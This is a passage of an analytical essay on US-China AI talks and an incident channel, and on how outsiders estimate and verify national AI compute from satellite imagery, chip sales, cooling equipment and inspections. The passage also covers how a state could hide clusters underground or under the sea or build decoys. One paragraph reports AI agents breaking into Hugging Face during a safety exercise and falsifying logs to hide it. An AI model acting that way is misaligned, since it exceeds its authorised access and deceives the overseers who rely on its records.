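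Officials have been milder than the *Global Times* experts. Asked about the slowdown proposals on 21 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open development. Xi was due in Washington two days later, so the ministry had a reason to avoid a quarrel. At the White House, Xi said AI must always remain "under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

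None of this shows what Chinese leaders privately believe about an American race to superintelligence. Editors choose which experts a state newspaper quotes, so the article is better evidence of what the Party wants readers to think than of what its intelligence services report. China has not released records comparable to the National Intelligence Estimates that historians used to study the missile gap. China's efforts to replace American chips show that it fears depending on them, but it would have reason to replace them whether or not it expected superintelligence.

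### One dialogue with two names

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit they announced that the talks would continue. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting what the White House called "SI incidents" and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) called "AI incidents".

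The US and China used different names for the same agenda. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. He said Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept its own term.

Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" could still mislead a foreign analyst. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". In the technical sense this would be an extraordinary claim, but he probably meant that his country led in AI. Chinese diplomats know this, but a translated summary or a program that scans American speeches might miss the distinction.

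The incident channel could prevent a more dangerous mistake, in which one government takes an accident for an attack. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could think the United States had attacked it. Paul Triolo told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely reason to use the channel. But both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so a message would be more convincing with technical evidence.

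On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It may make American AI safer, but it gives China no way to check how much progress the companies have made.

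Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover AI testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US government issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not settle the chip dispute, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

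Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such promise in any written statement from the meeting. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more broadly that AI must always remain under human control. Without an agreed text, each government can decide later what it promised. Officials scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. The presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

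## Can outsiders check claims about compute and data centres?

Neither the White House accord nor the AI dialogue has yet opened one country's data centres to the other's inspectors. But anyone can buy satellite photographs of the data centres, for between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts can use these photographs to estimate how many chips a building could hold.

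### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find and identify data centres. They usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report or a permit. After the *New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings, which looked like those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Warehouses can be just as large, but a data centre has cooling equipment with fans, rows of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation nearby.

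The cooling equipment is the main clue to a building's power, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

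IT power is what the computers draw. The overhead factor is a little more than 1 because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. Cooling equipment needs electricity too, so a site's total power is about 20% higher than its IT power at giant cloud companies such as Google and about 40% higher elsewhere. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit stated how much water the towers could handle, which works out at almost exactly the same figure.

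Analysts estimate how many chips a data centre holds by dividing its IT power by what each chip needs, including the chip's share of the servers and network. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 MW by themselves, but estimates of the total vary. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, assume 10 MW for every 10,000 chips, or 100 MW in all. Epoch AI's allowance for a newer Nvidia server would give 122 MW. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total at about 150 MW. A building with 130 MW of IT power could therefore hold anywhere from about 87,000 to 130,000 H100s.

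If a data centre's owner doesn't disclose its chips, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It then compares those chips' peak speed with the H100's to get a figure in H100-equivalents.

### How large the errors are

According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice what the model predicts. In practice, its predictions have been between 77% and 118% of figures from other sources. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the same sites used in the comparison, so it may do worse on new ones.

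Analysts can also misread what they see. Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller mistake would have been harder to notice. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that they cut their figure for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert told them they had counted the wrong buildings. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans on the outside.

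### One campus in Texas

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good test of the method because the companies have disclosed a lot about it. Crusoe is building its eight data centres, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six sources for each building's total power, including the cooling equipment, the power supply and company statements. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. The table shows the calculation for one building, using figures from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

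| Step | One building |
|---|---|
| Total power | 147 MW |
| IT power | 103 MW |
| Power per chip, with its share of servers and network | About 2 kilowatts |
| Chips | 50,000 Nvidia Blackwells |
| Compute | 127,000 H100-equivalents |

Crusoe itself gave the number of chips. An analyst working only from the cooling equipment might be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, and so could say only that the building held between about 91,000 and 178,000 H100-equivalents.

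It is even harder to tell when a building starts operating. By 24 March 2026 the third and fourth buildings looked complete from above, and Epoch AI counted them as running in its April report, which put the campus at 0.6 GW. The main sign that they weren't running was that fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. On 22 April a post by Oracle implied that only the first two buildings were operating, and Epoch AI halved its figure. It then estimated that the third and fourth had started by 23 May. But *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, a newsletter from Cleanview, which tracks such projects, reports that they were still offline in June, citing a Crusoe press release.

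On 10 September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI now lists all eight as operating, with 824 MW and just over a million H100-equivalents, but Oracle has given no date for the last two. The researchers estimated that the eighth building would be ready in early November, assuming it would take the same seven months as the third had from a similar stage. The seven-month figure was based on the third building starting in April, but they now think it started in late May. If so, the eighth would be ready in late November at the earliest.

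Epoch AI published its corrections, which few intelligence agencies would do. But it overestimated the computing at the Abilene data centre until the owner of the chips corrected it. An outside estimate of how much computing a company has running can therefore depend on what the company itself says.

### Announced and built

Abilene is the first of seven American sites in Stargate, a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The table compares the sites' planned power with what satellite images and company statements showed in spring 2026. The data come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) and its later correction for Abilene.

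| Site | Planned total power | State of the site in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Two of eight buildings running (0.3 GW) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Roofing under way on the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundation work |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roofing on the first building |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work |
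| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work on the first building |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 0.3 GW | Some cleared land |

About 3% of the planned power was in use. After Oracle's September statement, Abilene alone brought this to about 9%. The companies had not claimed more, since they expect to finish most of the sites at the end of 2028. But a foreign official who took the $500 billion as a measure of existing American compute would have overestimated it at least tenfold. Plans also change. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the neighbouring site.

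Honest figures for the same site can also differ. The developer of the Shackelford campus reports 1.4 GW of IT power, while Epoch AI lists 2 GW, which includes the cooling needed in a Texas summer. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* showed none of this capacity online.

The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with satellite images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. It found inconsistencies at both, and advises against relying only on construction timelines, permits or company publications. But it cites researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that analysts can learn little from satellite images about the number of chips, their type or how much power they use.

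### Counting the world's chips

Analysts can check these site estimates against the number of chips that manufacturers have sold. This is possible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory they need. A government that claimed to have five million H100-equivalents would need to have bought or made the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small companies and some unknown. ("Chips" here probably means H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI puts the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 at about 20 million of those.) Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could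 trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this rough estimate as an approximate limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. A million chips is about as much compute as the whole Abilene campus will have.

Outsiders can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre database covered 45% of the world's AI compute on 6 November 2026, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 78%. Much of the rest probably belongs to well-known companies and sits in ordinary data centres too small to attract attention. Outsiders often don't know who is using a site either, because AI companies rent computing power under confidential contracts.

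### Chinese sites

Analysts have less evidence to work with in China. Permit publication varies by country, and Chinese substations are often indoors, which hides one of the three features that identify a data centre. Epoch AI has still analysed several Chinese sites. Its *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia that opened in stages from June 2025. To infer that each building was running, the researchers used the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images, and in one case the cars parked outside. They estimated that the campus had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is 7% of the compute at the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

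Converting a site's power into compute is the least reliable step. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips and that about a quarter of its racks are empty, as in the surrounding district. On those assumptions, Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. If Huawei had somehow equipped the same buildings with smuggled Nvidia Blackwells, with the same share of racks empty, they would hold about twice as much compute and look the same from above.

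Huawei's production puts some limit on how many chips Chinese companies can plausibly claim to have. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, so a Chinese company that claimed to have several million of them at the end of 2025 would have been exaggerating. Huawei is also short of memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if the company smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China supplied, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

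Ownership is also often uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, about another large site in Inner Mongolia, says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, noted in May that projects already in operation accounted for 7.46% of Inner Mongolia's planned investment in AI computing. That is close to Stargate's share, so readers of Chinese announcements, like readers of American ones, could mistake planned investment for operating projects. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

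### Hiding a cluster on land

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a cluster has to be for outsiders to miss it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of that size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits into a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

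Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test, of a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and none of the owners was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal deliberately, but that nobody could rule one out. Electricity records would help, but an investigator needs the utility's cooperation, and crypto mines and smelters also draw a large, steady load.

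Some worrying projects need far fewer chips than this. If DeepSeek's figures are right, it could have trained V3 in two months on a cluster of about 2,000 chips, well below the size that satellites reliably find.

### Under the sea

A government might also put its chips on the seabed, where the water would carry away the heat. Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander runs two commercial modules off the island of Hainan. Teague and colleagues estimate that a state would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each to train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. No one has verifiably put a capsule that uses that much power under water. Existing types of submarine cable could supply the electricity.

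Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about every three hours. If stoppages rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. On land, technicians fix many of these faults by reseating a connector or cleaning a cable, which nobody can do in a sealed capsule. A state could install many spares and accept the delays, but only if it valued secrecy more than cost or speed.

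Such a site would be hard to find once it was running. The heat would disperse before it noticeably warmed the surface, except in shallow or calm water. An underwater microphone would have to come within about 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the country's territorial waters, and the hum it picked up would sound much like a wind farm or a ship's generator. Its construction would be easier to spot. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables, and satellites can follow them even with their transponders off.

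Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking factory would make a better hiding place. Lorries and workers can come and go there without attracting attention, and technicians can reach the chips. A land site would still have to get rid of its heat, so it might be easier to detect once running.

### What inspectors could add

Most studies of verification methods assume that governments have agreed to some checking. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors would have to confirm both that declared computing was what its owner said and that no undeclared computing was taking place, in secret buildings or on spare chips in known ones. The paper describes six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power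 use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. It classes satellite images as a less robust supplement.

Most of the technical tools are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they may expose cheating late. A defector first exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme some fifteen years after it began. Another survey from 2025, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, lists up to a hundred measures. Koopmanschap and Barten compared it with seven other proposals and found that most concentrate on monitoring known sites and pay less attention to finding hidden ones. As clusters get smaller, finding hidden sites is the first task to become impossible.

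### Where a bluffer would turn

A government that exaggerates its compute will find it hard to keep up the claim for long, because chip sales and satellite images would contradict it. A larger claim would be harder to keep up, since the government would have to account for more buildings and chips. But the claim might still last long enough to affect a crisis. Two buildings at Abilene looked finished for at least two months before they ran, and a crisis can be over in less time than that.

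A state could also build decoys. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. A shell with a substation, generators and working fans but no chips would therefore cost about a third as much as a real data centre. Parked cars and running fans, which helped convince the researchers that Horinger was in use, would be cheap to add. The deception would work better for a country that makes its own chips, because outsiders can only estimate its output, than for one that buys from Nvidia, whose purchases would be too low for its buildings. Decoys would make a rival less sure that a strike would destroy the real chips, but they would also make the programme look larger than it was, which could provoke the strike.

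Hiding a very large cluster is also risky. A rival that finds one has reason to think there are others, and may assume the worst about why it was hidden. But a government doesn't need a secret building to train a model in secret. A tenth of Abilene's chips would make a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and data centres typically average only 60 to 80% of their power capacity. Nobody looking at the roof could tell whether the chips were serving customers, training a military model or sitting idle.

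Claims about algorithms are even harder to check. A country that is visibly short of chips has little to gain from inventing data centres, but it can claim to have found a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute. Counting its chips could not disprove this. Outsiders could test the claim if the country released the model, but it could say that the model was secret. A real advance that the country did not announce would be just as hard to detect. It would also make the hardware easier to hide, because a project that once needed 100,000 chips might then need 10,000, near the limit of what satellites reliably find.

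### The danger of a partial check

Outsiders can check buildings much better than algorithms, so a government could use access to its buildings to gain trust in its claims about algorithms. It might let foreign experts count the chips in one data centre and then expect them to believe what it said about its AI model. German officers did something similar when they chose which air bases foreign visitors saw.

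Analysts can also overestimate their own ability to find hidden sites. A database that covers 45% of the world's AI compute doesn't give them a 45% chance of finding a secret cluster, because most of the sites in it belong to owners who announced them, applied for permits or did nothing to hide them. Corona could settle the argument over Soviet missiles because launchers had to stand where a camera could see them, but a small cluster can be hidden in a factory. In the earlier example of a suspicious government, finding no signs of a secret project was a good reason to call off a strike only if the search would find more than about 43% of such projects. A government that overestimates its search may relax after finding nothing, even though that is very weak evidence that no project exists.
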